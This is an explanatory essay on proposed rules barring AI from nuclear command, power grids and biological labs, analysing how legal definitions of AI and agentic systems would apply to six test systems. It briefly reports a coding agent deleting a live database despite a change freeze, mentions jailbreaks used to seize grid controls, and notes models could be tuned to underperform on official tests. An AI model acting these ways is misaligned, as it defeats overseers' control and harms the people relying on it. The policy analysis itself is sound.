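# Keeping AI out of nuclear command, power grids and wet labs: what such a rule would have to define

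## What the proposals ask for and what any such rule must define

An exclusion rule for artificial intelligence (AI) is a law, treaty or policy that bars AI from a class of systems, or from one function inside them. The rules usually proposed cover systems that could kill many people if they failed or were misused, such as the apparatus for ordering a nuclear strike, the electricity grid, and laboratories that work with dangerous microbes. Scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked for these rules, and several serving politicians have asked for something close. An exclusion rule is harder to write than to support, because its drafters must define everyday words such as "AI" and "control" precisely enough to determine which equipment is permitted.

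### Who is asking, and what they fear

More than 200 public figures published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning prohibitions that hold under any circumstances. According to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), the original signatories included ten Nobel laureates and scientists from the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list has since passed 300 names. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

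As their first example, the organisers suggest a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems. They stress that the campaign endorses no particular red line, and they leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

The organisers' examples also include suggested bans on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure and on AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. These bans bear on grids and biology, but they address AI that attacks a grid or helps someone make a weapon, not AI that runs a substation or a laboratory. Whether AI should control critical infrastructure did come up at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting in London in December 2025, where some participants wanted AI to recommend actions on it but never to execute them.

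The harms in the Global Call range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and many don't involve deadly machinery. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a record of the London discussion, describes in more detail how things might go wrong. In a nuclear crisis, fast machine analysis could shorten the time for a decision so much that human oversight becomes nominal, or an AI system could misread an adversary's move and set off an automated response that nobody can halt in time. In energy or water, one error could spread from system to system. Participants also worried about jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards, because someone who jailbreaks a model running part of a grid could control that part. These are the expectations of 76 experts speaking without attribution, not findings from accidents, and The Future Society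 cautions that the red lines it lists had notable support but no full consensus.

Some of the feared failures are less dramatic and could happen without an AI resisting anyone. A House of Lords Library briefing, drawing on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight of AI systems.

The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports on a declaration in which laureates asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A treaty in those words would permit careful integration, so someone would have to define what counts as careful. The UN General Assembly has also taken up AI in nuclear command, in resolution 80/23. In the US Senate, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in 2026 that, according to Gizmodo,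 would require a high-ranking defence official to approve a set of "high-consequence actions", including the use of AI in nuclear weapon deployment. The bill would require permission for such uses rather than ban them, though the same slogan is often used for both approaches.

The British proposal is wider and looser. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister, that nations should unite behind one principle: humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

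- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham most fears AI that builds better AI with little or no human involvement. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute believes AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it is "highly uncertain". It also warns in the letter that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*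 (The Straits Times).

None of the four guardrails bars AI from a particular setting. Burnham is asking whether people control AI, while an exclusion rule limits which systems AI may operate. The two demands are connected, because people who cannot control an AI cannot control the systems it runs, but a country could meet either one without meeting the other. For example, a closely supervised AI that operates a substation would meet Burnham's demand but break a rule excluding AI from the grid. An unsupervised AI that writes advertisements would comply with that rule but fail to meet Burnham's demand.

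A statement launched by the leaders of Finland and Norway in September 2026, and endorsed by twenty-two leaders, takes a similar form to the British one. It holds that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the text sets no technical thresholds for intervention. President Trump has rejected the whole approach. In a September post carried in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026), he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Nuclear command seems to be a partial exception, since the organisers of the Global Call point out that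 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

### One sentence with five open terms

Boiled down to something a voter could support, the demand for exclusion might read:

> No AI or agentic system may control a system that poses a deadly threat.

Call this the specimen rule. It sounds complete. An engineer who had to obey it would come back with questions about nearly every word.

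"AI" has no single legal meaning. A broad definition could cover decades-old automation that nobody thinks of as intelligent, while one written around today's chatbots would not cover whatever replaces them.

"Agentic" describes an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a robot's software, with limited human direction. The words "or agentic" add nothing if every agent is already an AI system, and the word "AI" makes the wording far too broad if the drafters only wanted to stop agents. Agency also comes in degrees. One program may ask a person to confirm each step, while another works alone for a week and then reports.

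The rule must also define "control", the role it forbids. Software can open a valve, advise an operator to open it, or filter which alarms reach the operator's screen. With advice or filtering, the operator may end up doing what the software would have done. How much of modern industry the rule covers depends on whether these count as control.

The protected system is also hard to define. A nuclear missile kills when it works as designed, but a power grid kills mostly when it stops and hospitals and heating lose power, so the phrase "poses a deadly threat" fits it badly. A laboratory may be harmless one day and dangerous the next, depending on what is in the freezer. A rule must also define where each system ends. The forecasting contractor, the maintenance laptop and the payroll office, for example, all belong to the grid company in some sense.

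The last term to define is "deadly". Cars and faulty infusion pumps kill people, but campaigners for red lines are not usually thinking of either. A workable rule needs a consequence threshold, a level of possible harm above which it applies. It must also specify how likely that harm has to be, since almost any machine could kill many people in a sufficiently contrived accident.

The five definitions also interact. Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive when it covers things it should not and under-inclusive when it misses things it should cover, and a drafter can trade one kind of error against the other by adjusting different terms in the rule. A very broad definition of "AI" does limited damage if "control" means only giving the final command. If "control" is also defined broadly, the rule could forbid grid operators from consulting a computer-generated weather forecast.

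Even a well-drafted rule would need someone to check that people obey it. The organisers of the Global Call imagine a treaty, national laws under it, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Participants at the London meeting were less sure that checking would work. The Future Society recorded their warning that red lines may become purely symbolic without technical verification. It also noted that an outsider can hardly tell whether the human who approves a machine's suggestion has thought about it.

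### Learned software, and the three settings

Much of the argument depends on how a piece of software came to behave as it does. In a rule-based system, people write explicit rules, such as one that switches off a pump if the temperature passes 90 degrees. In machine learning, developers collect examples, such as records of weather and electricity use for thousands of past days, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs fit those examples. A neural network is one such model, made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and a large language model is a very big neural network fitted to text. An engineer can read a rule-based program line by line and, if it is small enough, work out what it will do in every case. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, so developers rely heavily on testing. Hand-written rules can also be unsafe, because they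 may be wrong or may not cover a situation their authors never imagined. Many real products combine hand-written rules with machine learning.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment used to detect a possible attack, decide how to respond and carry out a launch order. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. Crews assess the data and brief the leadership. If a leader orders a strike, communication links carry the coded order to submarines, missile silos and bombers, where other crews confirm that it is genuine before they act. A long-range missile can cross between continents in about half an hour, so people have only minutes to assess the warning and decide. NC3 includes many systems, some of which look ordinary, such as a radio transmitter or a staff calendar, but specialists worry about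 AI in NC3 as a whole. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Arms Control Association lists the integration of AI into NC3 among the factors aggravating a risk of nuclear war that it already considers the highest since the Cold War.

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers, as distinct from office computers that handle documents and payments. A wrong command can break a machine or cut off supply to a city. In a power grid, sensors measure voltage and current, small industrial computers near the equipment react to the measurements, and a control centre gathers the data so that operators can see the network and send instructions. People supervise the system, but much of it has to act before a person could read an alarm, because supply and demand must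 match at every moment and some faults do damage within a fraction of a second.

A wet lab handles physical material such as cells, viruses and chemicals, rather than only computing. The distinction matters for safety because a dangerous design can't infect anyone until someone makes it. That step used to require trained people working at a bench. Now robots can do part of the pipetting and measuring, some facilities accept orders over the internet, and in a self-driving lab software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Most wet labs work on nothing that could start an epidemic, which is one reason the term "biological laboratories" poorly describes what the campaigners fear.

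### Six systems to try the wording on

The problems with an abstract definition often show only when it is applied to a particular machine. The six examples below come from the three settings or closely related ones. Only some learn from data, and they vary widely in how close they are to the possible harm.

1. A protective relay with fixed settings. It measures the current on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a limit that an engineer has set. It acts in a fraction of a second and asks nobody.
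2. A neural network that forecasts electricity demand. Its developers trained it on past consumption and weather. It produces a figure for each hour of the next day, and the grid's operators use the figures to decide which power stations to run.
3. A learned classifier in a missile-warning system. It receives satellite data, labels each heat source as a probable missile launch or as something else, such as a fire, and sends the label to a human crew.
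4. A rule-based system that passes on launch authority. If a set of written conditions holds, for instance that contact with the national leadership has broken off and sensors register nuclear explosions, the software transfers the authority to launch to a designated crew. Programmers wrote every condition by hand.
5. A language model that can order experiments from a robotic lab. A researcher gives it a goal. It writes a protocol, submits the order, reads the results and picks the next experiment.
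6. A chatbot with which an officer drafts a memo. The officer serves on a nuclear command staff, types in some notes, corrects the text that comes back and sends it to a superior. The chatbot has no connection to any warning or launch equipment.

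## What counts as an AI system

Of the six test systems, only the relay and the launch-authority software learned nothing from data. Someone worried about nuclear war would presumably want a rule to cover the launch-authority software before anything else on the list. Its status under the main legal definitions of AI is also the least certain of the six.

### Three definitions, one family

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system in 2019, and its members approved a revised definition in November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they can affect a physical or virtual environment.

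Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, uses almost the same words and adds that the system must operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in draft in February and in final form in July, explain how to read each element. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

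The American definition stays closer to the OECD's 2019 text. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for "human-defined objectives". The definition's second sentence describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, abstracting what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using those models to formulate options. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill that would, among other things, bar the Department of Defense from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, adopts this definition.

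Most of the elements in these texts exclude very little. The European Commission reads "machine-based" widely enough to include quantum computers and biological systems that compute. A program meets the Commission's test of autonomy if it produces an output by itself, even when a person types in every input. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act uses the word "may". *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025), a survey of one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, shows how little autonomy a definition can require. A computer asked to show a photograph of a dog sets about two million pixels without further instruction. Weitzel also concludes that any working machine would meet the requirement to influence an environment.

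The wording on objectives could matter more. Weitzel objects that a definition limited to "human-defined objectives", the American wording, would leave out a rogue system pursuing goals nobody gave it, which is the system legislators most want to restrain. Weitzel thinks the European wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", has the same flaw. The objection is weaker there, because the European Commission accepts that implicit objectives may arise from training data and that an observer may deduce them from behaviour. It has some force against the American wording, though a court could hold that whoever gave the system its first task had defined an objective.

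### What "infers" requires

The European definition of an AI system depends mostly on the verb "infer". *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) treats inference as the deciding feature, since ordinary software can satisfy the other elements too.

Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, ties inference to the way people build a system. It names two kinds of technique: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which experts encode facts and rules and the software draws conclusions from them. The recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

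The European Commission gives examples of software on the excluded side:

- database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards
- a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula
- predictors so simple that an average would do as well, such as one that takes last week's mean temperature as tomorrow's forecast

It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules that doctors supplied, as AI systems. Both the chess program and the diagnostic system consist of rules that people wrote. The difference seems to be that the diagnostic system "reasons" from encoded knowledge while the chess program merely executes a procedure, and a programmer could describe many products either way.

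Weitzel thinks defining AI by inference is unsound. If inference means using a model to derive new information from old, a mercury thermometer infers the temperature and a sundial infers the hour. The Act tries to exclude such devices by requiring that inference go beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel responds with Alan Turing's proof that a very simple machine, which reads and changes one symbol at a time on a paper tape, can carry out any computation. On this argument, a large language model is also basic data processing, in enormous quantity.

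That argument rules out distinguishing AI by the operations a computer performs, but it is weaker against a test based on where the program came from. The European Commission describes basic data processing as following fixed, human-programmed rules, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life. Turing's proof does not affect that distinction, because two programs can perform the same operations even though a person wrote one and a training run produced the other.

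### Why estimation and optimisation are the hard case

A test based on origin runs into trouble of its own with the mathematics that engineers used long before anyone spoke of machine learning. Suppose a grid company forecasts demand from temperature with a straight line, demand = a + b × temperature. A person chose the straight line, but a computer finds the two numbers a and b by looking for the values that make the total squared error on past records as small as possible:

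$$\sum_i \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here *y* is the demand on a past day, *x* is the temperature and *f* is the formula. A developer can train a neural network for the same forecast by minimising the same sum. The network has a far more flexible *f*, with perhaps a million adjustable numbers instead of two.

Poretschkin and Naeven sort such methods by how much the data decide:

- Level 0: people fix the whole mapping from input to output.
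- Level 1: people fix the formula and data supply the numbers in it, as with the straight line.
- Level 2: data select among structures that people listed in advance, for instance by picking which of twenty variables to keep.
- Level 3: data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions.
- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in deep neural networks and large language models.

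Levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's description of deriving models from data, and Level 0 does not. The threshold between them is uncertain, and the European Commission's guidelines make it more so. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", on the ground that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, a system that can infer does go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven find the passage confusing and set out two readings. On the first, Level 1 is outside the definition and Level 2 is borderline. On the second, any fitting to data is enough, so even the straight line counts as AI.

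Optimisation has the same problem. Control rooms have long used programs that search for the cheapest mix of power stations to meet demand. The European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI. Yet it also excludes classical heuristics and aids to optimisation, and suggests that many years of established use is a sign that software is not AI. Some of the excluded software has learned from data, such as a satellite network system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and help distribute power and bandwidth, with performance similar to older methods. But the Commission also gives machine learning that predicts energy consumption as an example of AI. A grid company whose software has learned to predict demand and then distributes generation could cite one example to argue that the software is AI, or the other to argue that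 it isn't.

This vagueness may be tolerable in the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the duties depend on risk. A firm that wrongly classifies its regression model as AI therefore usually loses little. If an exclusion rule used the same definition, it would be unclear which software was banned, and grid operators might have to switch off software they have used for decades.

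### Counting only software that learned from data

One response is to drop the logic-based family and define AI as machine learning. Weitzel favours this where the aim is to regulate the most powerful systems, because those are all machine learning systems today. A rule could borrow the U.S. Code's separate definition of machine learning as an application of AI that lets systems learn and improve from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed". Calling machine learning an application of AI implies that Congress meant "artificial intelligence" to be the wider term.

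A rule that covered only systems that learn from data would exclude the relay, because its settings are fixed. The rule would still need a decision about Level 1, because without one it would ban the straight-line forecast as well as neural networks.

The bigger problem is that the launch-authority software would clearly be legal, as would the hand-written logic of the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system. Weitzel accepts leaving out hand-written systems because they have not shown the same capacity as learned ones. That reasoning suits a law about powerful models but not one about deadly settings, where the most dangerous software could be a few lines of simple code.

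A contractor could also get around the rule fairly easily by training a decision tree on old fault records and having a programmer type in its branches as ordinary rules. Poretschkin and Naeven study something close to this in credit scoring, where whether a customer gets credit may depend on a short table of points derived from a statistical model. They conclude that one has to examine the whole workflow, including what human experts changed, and not only the finished product. An inspector who had only the finished code could not tell whether the numbers in it were chosen by a person or derived from data.

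### Technique, function, capability and compute

A law can define AI by the techniques used to build it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software built with any method in an annex that included machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimisation. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), by researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, objected that this would classify almost all software as AI, and the member states' negotiators removed the annex. Canada's 2023 draft law, reproduced in the compilation *International definitions of AI*, named genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning but added "or another technique", so the list set no limit. A developer can escape a list that lacks such a phrase by using a method invented after the law passed. Both kinds of list also cover spam filters and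 programs that play games.

A functional definition classifies software by what it does. The first sentence of the American definition works this way, and so does an older definition in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which includes any artificial system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". That wording covers a protective relay, which responds to lightning strikes without human oversight. About a quarter of the jurisdictions in Weitzel's survey use definitions that would treat a sundial as AI. A supplier could get round a functional definition by calling the software's output "information" where the law mentions recommendations, or by dividing the function between two programs so that neither performs all of it.

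Capability means what a system can do, whatever it is used for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The demand forecast and the missile classifier could both be far smaller than that and still mislead the people who rely on them. A developer could also stay under a capability limit by combining several weaker models or by tuning a model to do badly on the official test. Tests for simpler capabilities would cover too much. For example, a test of whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings would include vending machines.

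Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, is the clearest basis for a threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. A Californian bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Less than four months after the legislature passed the bill, as Weitzel recounts, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that beat several leading ones on some tests and reportedly cost about $5.5 million to train. Developers had also learned to improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, and a threshold on training compute does not count that computation.

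Compute is the wrong measure for deadly settings. Training a forecasting network with a million parameters on a hundred passes through 100,000 hourly records, or about eleven years of data, takes about 6 × 10^13 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per example. That is less than a hundred-billionth of the European threshold, and roughly the same would be true of many small classifiers. A chatbot used to draft an officer's memo, however, might well exceed the threshold.

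### The six systems under the three definitions

The table applies each definition to the test systems. The EU Act does not apply to purely military systems, so for the nuclear examples the European column shows only whether they meet the Act's definition.

| Test system | OECD, 2023 | EU Article 3(1), with recital 12 and the guidelines | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay with fixed settings | **Arguable**, probably no. Comparing a current with a limit is hardly "inferring", but the definition has no express exception for hand-written rules. | No. "Rules defined solely by natural persons." | **Arguable.** It makes "decisions influencing real" environments, but it does not "abstract" perceptions "into models". |
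| 2. Neural-network demand forecast | Yes. It "infers" how to generate "predictions". | Yes. Machine learning; the guidelines give energy forecasting as an example. | Yes. "Predictions", through all three steps. |
| 3. Learned missile-warning classifier | Yes. It "infers" a label from sensor input. | Yes. Machine learning from labelled examples. | Yes. It perceives, has a model and uses "model inference". |
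| 4. Hand-written launch-authority rules | **Arguable.** The OECD includes "knowledge-based approaches", but the software may only execute conditions. | **Arguable.** "Rules defined solely by natural persons" points to no; the inclusion of expert systems points to yes. | **Arguable.** It makes a "decision" for a "human-defined" objective, but nothing in it forms a model in "an automated manner". |
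| 5. Language model that orders experiments | Yes. "Decisions" that influence a physical environment. | Yes. Machine learning that produces "decisions". | Yes. "Decisions", for a goal the researcher sets. |
| 6. Chatbot for memos | Yes. "Content". | Yes. Machine learning that produces "content". | **Arguable**, probably yes. "Content" is not on the list, but the model writes by making "predictions" about the next word. |

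Much of the doubt in the American column comes from the second sentence of the statute. If every AI system must meet its three steps, the relay and the launch software are probably not AI systems. If the steps only describe how AI systems typically work, the first sentence alone sets the definition, and both probably are. The text supports either reading. Under the Senate bill, a defence contractor could reasonably argue that hand-written launch software is not AI, but any argument for exempting the memo chatbot would have to rely on the limits the bill places on *use*.

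### Whether any definition can hold

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American legal principles. A definition should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. It should be precise enough to settle a particular case, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information they usually have, and flexible enough to remain usable as technology advances. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements and clearly meet only the last. Schuett concedes that these assessments are subjective, but the table above gives some support to the one about precision.

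Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and doubt that a right definition exists. They argue that the technologies change so quickly, and the boundaries between people, robots and "dumb" machines are becoming so hard to draw, that even a careful definition may soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. California, for example, worded its law on social media bots so broadly that anyone who owns an ordinary smartphone might count as a bot. Federal vehicle safety standards presumed a human driver, which could one day keep self-driving cars off the road even if they are the safest drivers. Casey and Lemley advise legislators to regulate behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must identify a robot, they want courts to decide case by case, guided by six functional criteria. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it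 and treat it as temporary.

Schuett gives similar advice but reaches it differently, proposing that lawmakers first decide which risk the law should reduce, then describe the source of that risk by combining technique, application and capability. The paper's example is a rule for facial recognition systems that serve law enforcement and use supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), with each element narrowing the rule's scope. In a later version of the paper, Schuett argued that the EU's 2021 proposal already did this in practice, because its lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined its scope, rather than the term "AI".

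The advice works well for nuclear launch. A rule that no software may hold or transfer launch authority would cover the hand-written system without any dispute over whether it is intelligent, and would not cover the memo chatbot. It would also not cover the missile-warning classifier, so anyone who fears a false alarm would need a second rule that restricts a different action.

On the power grid, a rule that no software may open a circuit breaker without human approval would ban protective relays, which engineers installed because no person can react in time. The rule could exempt devices with fixed settings or apply only to learned software, but either change would bring back a definition of AI by technique. Regulators would still have to decide whether a learned decision tree counts as AI after someone has rewritten it as ordinary rules, though only for software that operates breakers.

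A rule about functions also has to say where a system ends. Weitzel found that no law or policy in the survey defined "system", and gives the example of a hiring program that consults a weather app to decide how many outdoor workers it needs. If the app were part of the hiring system, its makers would have legal duties without knowing it. It is similarly unclear whether a demand forecast is part of the same system as the breaker-control program that uses it. Leaving such questions to judges is reasonable for ticket-scalping bots, because a court can correct a mistake afterwards. But a substation engineer needs the answer before switching the software on, and a government that wants to know whether a rival's launch system breaks a treaty may have no court to ask.

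## What counts as an agentic system

Much of the trouble with the word "AI" is that it can cover ordinary software, such as demand forecasts, that few campaigners want to ban. A drafter can exempt most of this software by banning only agentic systems, which act through tools to reach a goal. Grid companies could then stop arguing about whether a straight-line forecast is AI, because a forecast takes no action.

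The case for the narrower rule is that agents can cause harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty commercial agents, points out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to define agentic AI in state law, gives a smaller example. A Replit coding agent reportedly wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives, although its user had ordered a freeze on changes.

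Limiting the rule to agents would exempt more than forecasts, however. Of the six test systems, only the language model that orders experiments is plainly an agent. The relay and the memo chatbot would become legal, and few people would mind. But the missile-warning classifier, which only labels heat sources, would also become legal, as would probably the launch-authority software, which checks a list of conditions and plans nothing.

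### How researchers grade agency

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades, often broadly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, so a thermostat qualifies. One from 2023 requires a system to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

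Much of the recent work builds on Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
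- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions cover a long period.

A person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does all three steps itself.

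Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile a system by scoring its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5. Autonomy means acting without outside direction, goal complexity is how far a system can break a goal into subgoals and manage them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Efficacy combines a system's power over its environment with the kind of environment it is in. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. One with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical things. Each of the two higher levels of power adds another point, so comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 5. Their examples of systems that score 5 include fully autonomous controllers of critical infrastructure.

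They scored four real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A legal threshold based on autonomy alone would put a Go program in the same class as a language model that can operate a computer. If the threshold were based on generality instead, a chatbot would rank above a self-driving car, even though the car can physically injure people and the chatbot can't.

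Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
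5. Observer: the user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention (in a loose sense) and carry it out. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but asks before every step has high agency and little autonomy. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can set even a very capable agent to Level 1, the lowest level of autonomy.

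Graded scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades agents that companies build for themselves, adopts Feng's levels and traces the approach to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels used for self-driving cars come from the same tradition. A law that cites a level must also name the scale, because a permit for "consultant-level" systems could mean nearly opposite things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, sets Feng's levels beside a scale based on the AI's role. At Level 2 of the role-based scale, the AI is the "consultant" and takes a substantive part only when a person calls on it, whereas at Level 3 of Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

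An index needs a yes or a no for each product, so its compilers have to turn these gradations into cut-offs. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), used Chan's four characteristics and listed 67 systems. For the latest edition Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30. A product had to pass four tests of agency:

- It works at Feng's Level 2 or above.
- It can take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. A tool call is a request that the model sends to other software, such as a command to run a search.
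- It has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them, and it chooses its own tools.
- It copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

These tests suit a catalogue of widely used products, but they would make a poor safety rule. A system limited to two tool calls could look up a circuit breaker and open it. An agent built for one narrow job in a substation would fail the fourth test no matter how much damage it could do.

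### What governments have written

Few US laws or court decisions mention AI agents explicitly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). But the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, on electronic signatures, defines a similar term. An "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual" at the time. Congress wrote this definition so that contracts made by software would be valid. It doesn't require learning, planning or intelligence, so if a safety law borrowed it, the launch-authority software and the relay would probably both count as agents.

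California's SB 1106 shows how hard it is to draft a modern definition. The June 2026 version covered only "stochastic" AI, whose output involves an element of chance. The AI also had to have all three of these capabilities: pursuing multistep or abstract objectives by splitting up or delegating tasks, executing actions, and reaching beyond its own network or command line. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that an equally dangerous agent might not be stochastic, and that an agent able to act and use outside services would fall outside the definition if it lacked the remaining capability. The committee agreed that the definition was "neither simple nor broad".

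The July version of SB 1106 dropped the word "stochastic". To count as agentic AI, a system must be able to pursue abstract or many-step goals by "independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them". It must also adjust "its own behavior based on results rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and be able to act in the world, for example by executing code or making purchases. The list of examples ends with an incomplete phrase, "operating outside its own". Systems are exempt if they only respond to direct prompts and have neither outgoing network access nor access to a command line. A committee held the bill on 13 August (GovBuddy, *SB 1106*, 2026) and the session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments*, 2026), so the definition did not become law.

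The committee wanted a broad definition because it thought legislators could narrow a broad term later more easily than they could widen a narrow one. That suited SB 1106, which would only have required the state to list the agents it uses and consider agentic AI when analysing threats to critical infrastructure. A ban is different because it would immediately outlaw everything the definition covers.

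The committee also quotes a February 2026 OECD research paper, which describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI", however, generally refers to several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods. If the term is used that way, a rule against "agentic systems" might not cover an agent that works alone.

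The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, states that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. It adds that some software agents make decisions using deterministic rules. The words "or agentic" may therefore widen the specimen rule, since they could cover hand-written software that falls outside the definition of AI.

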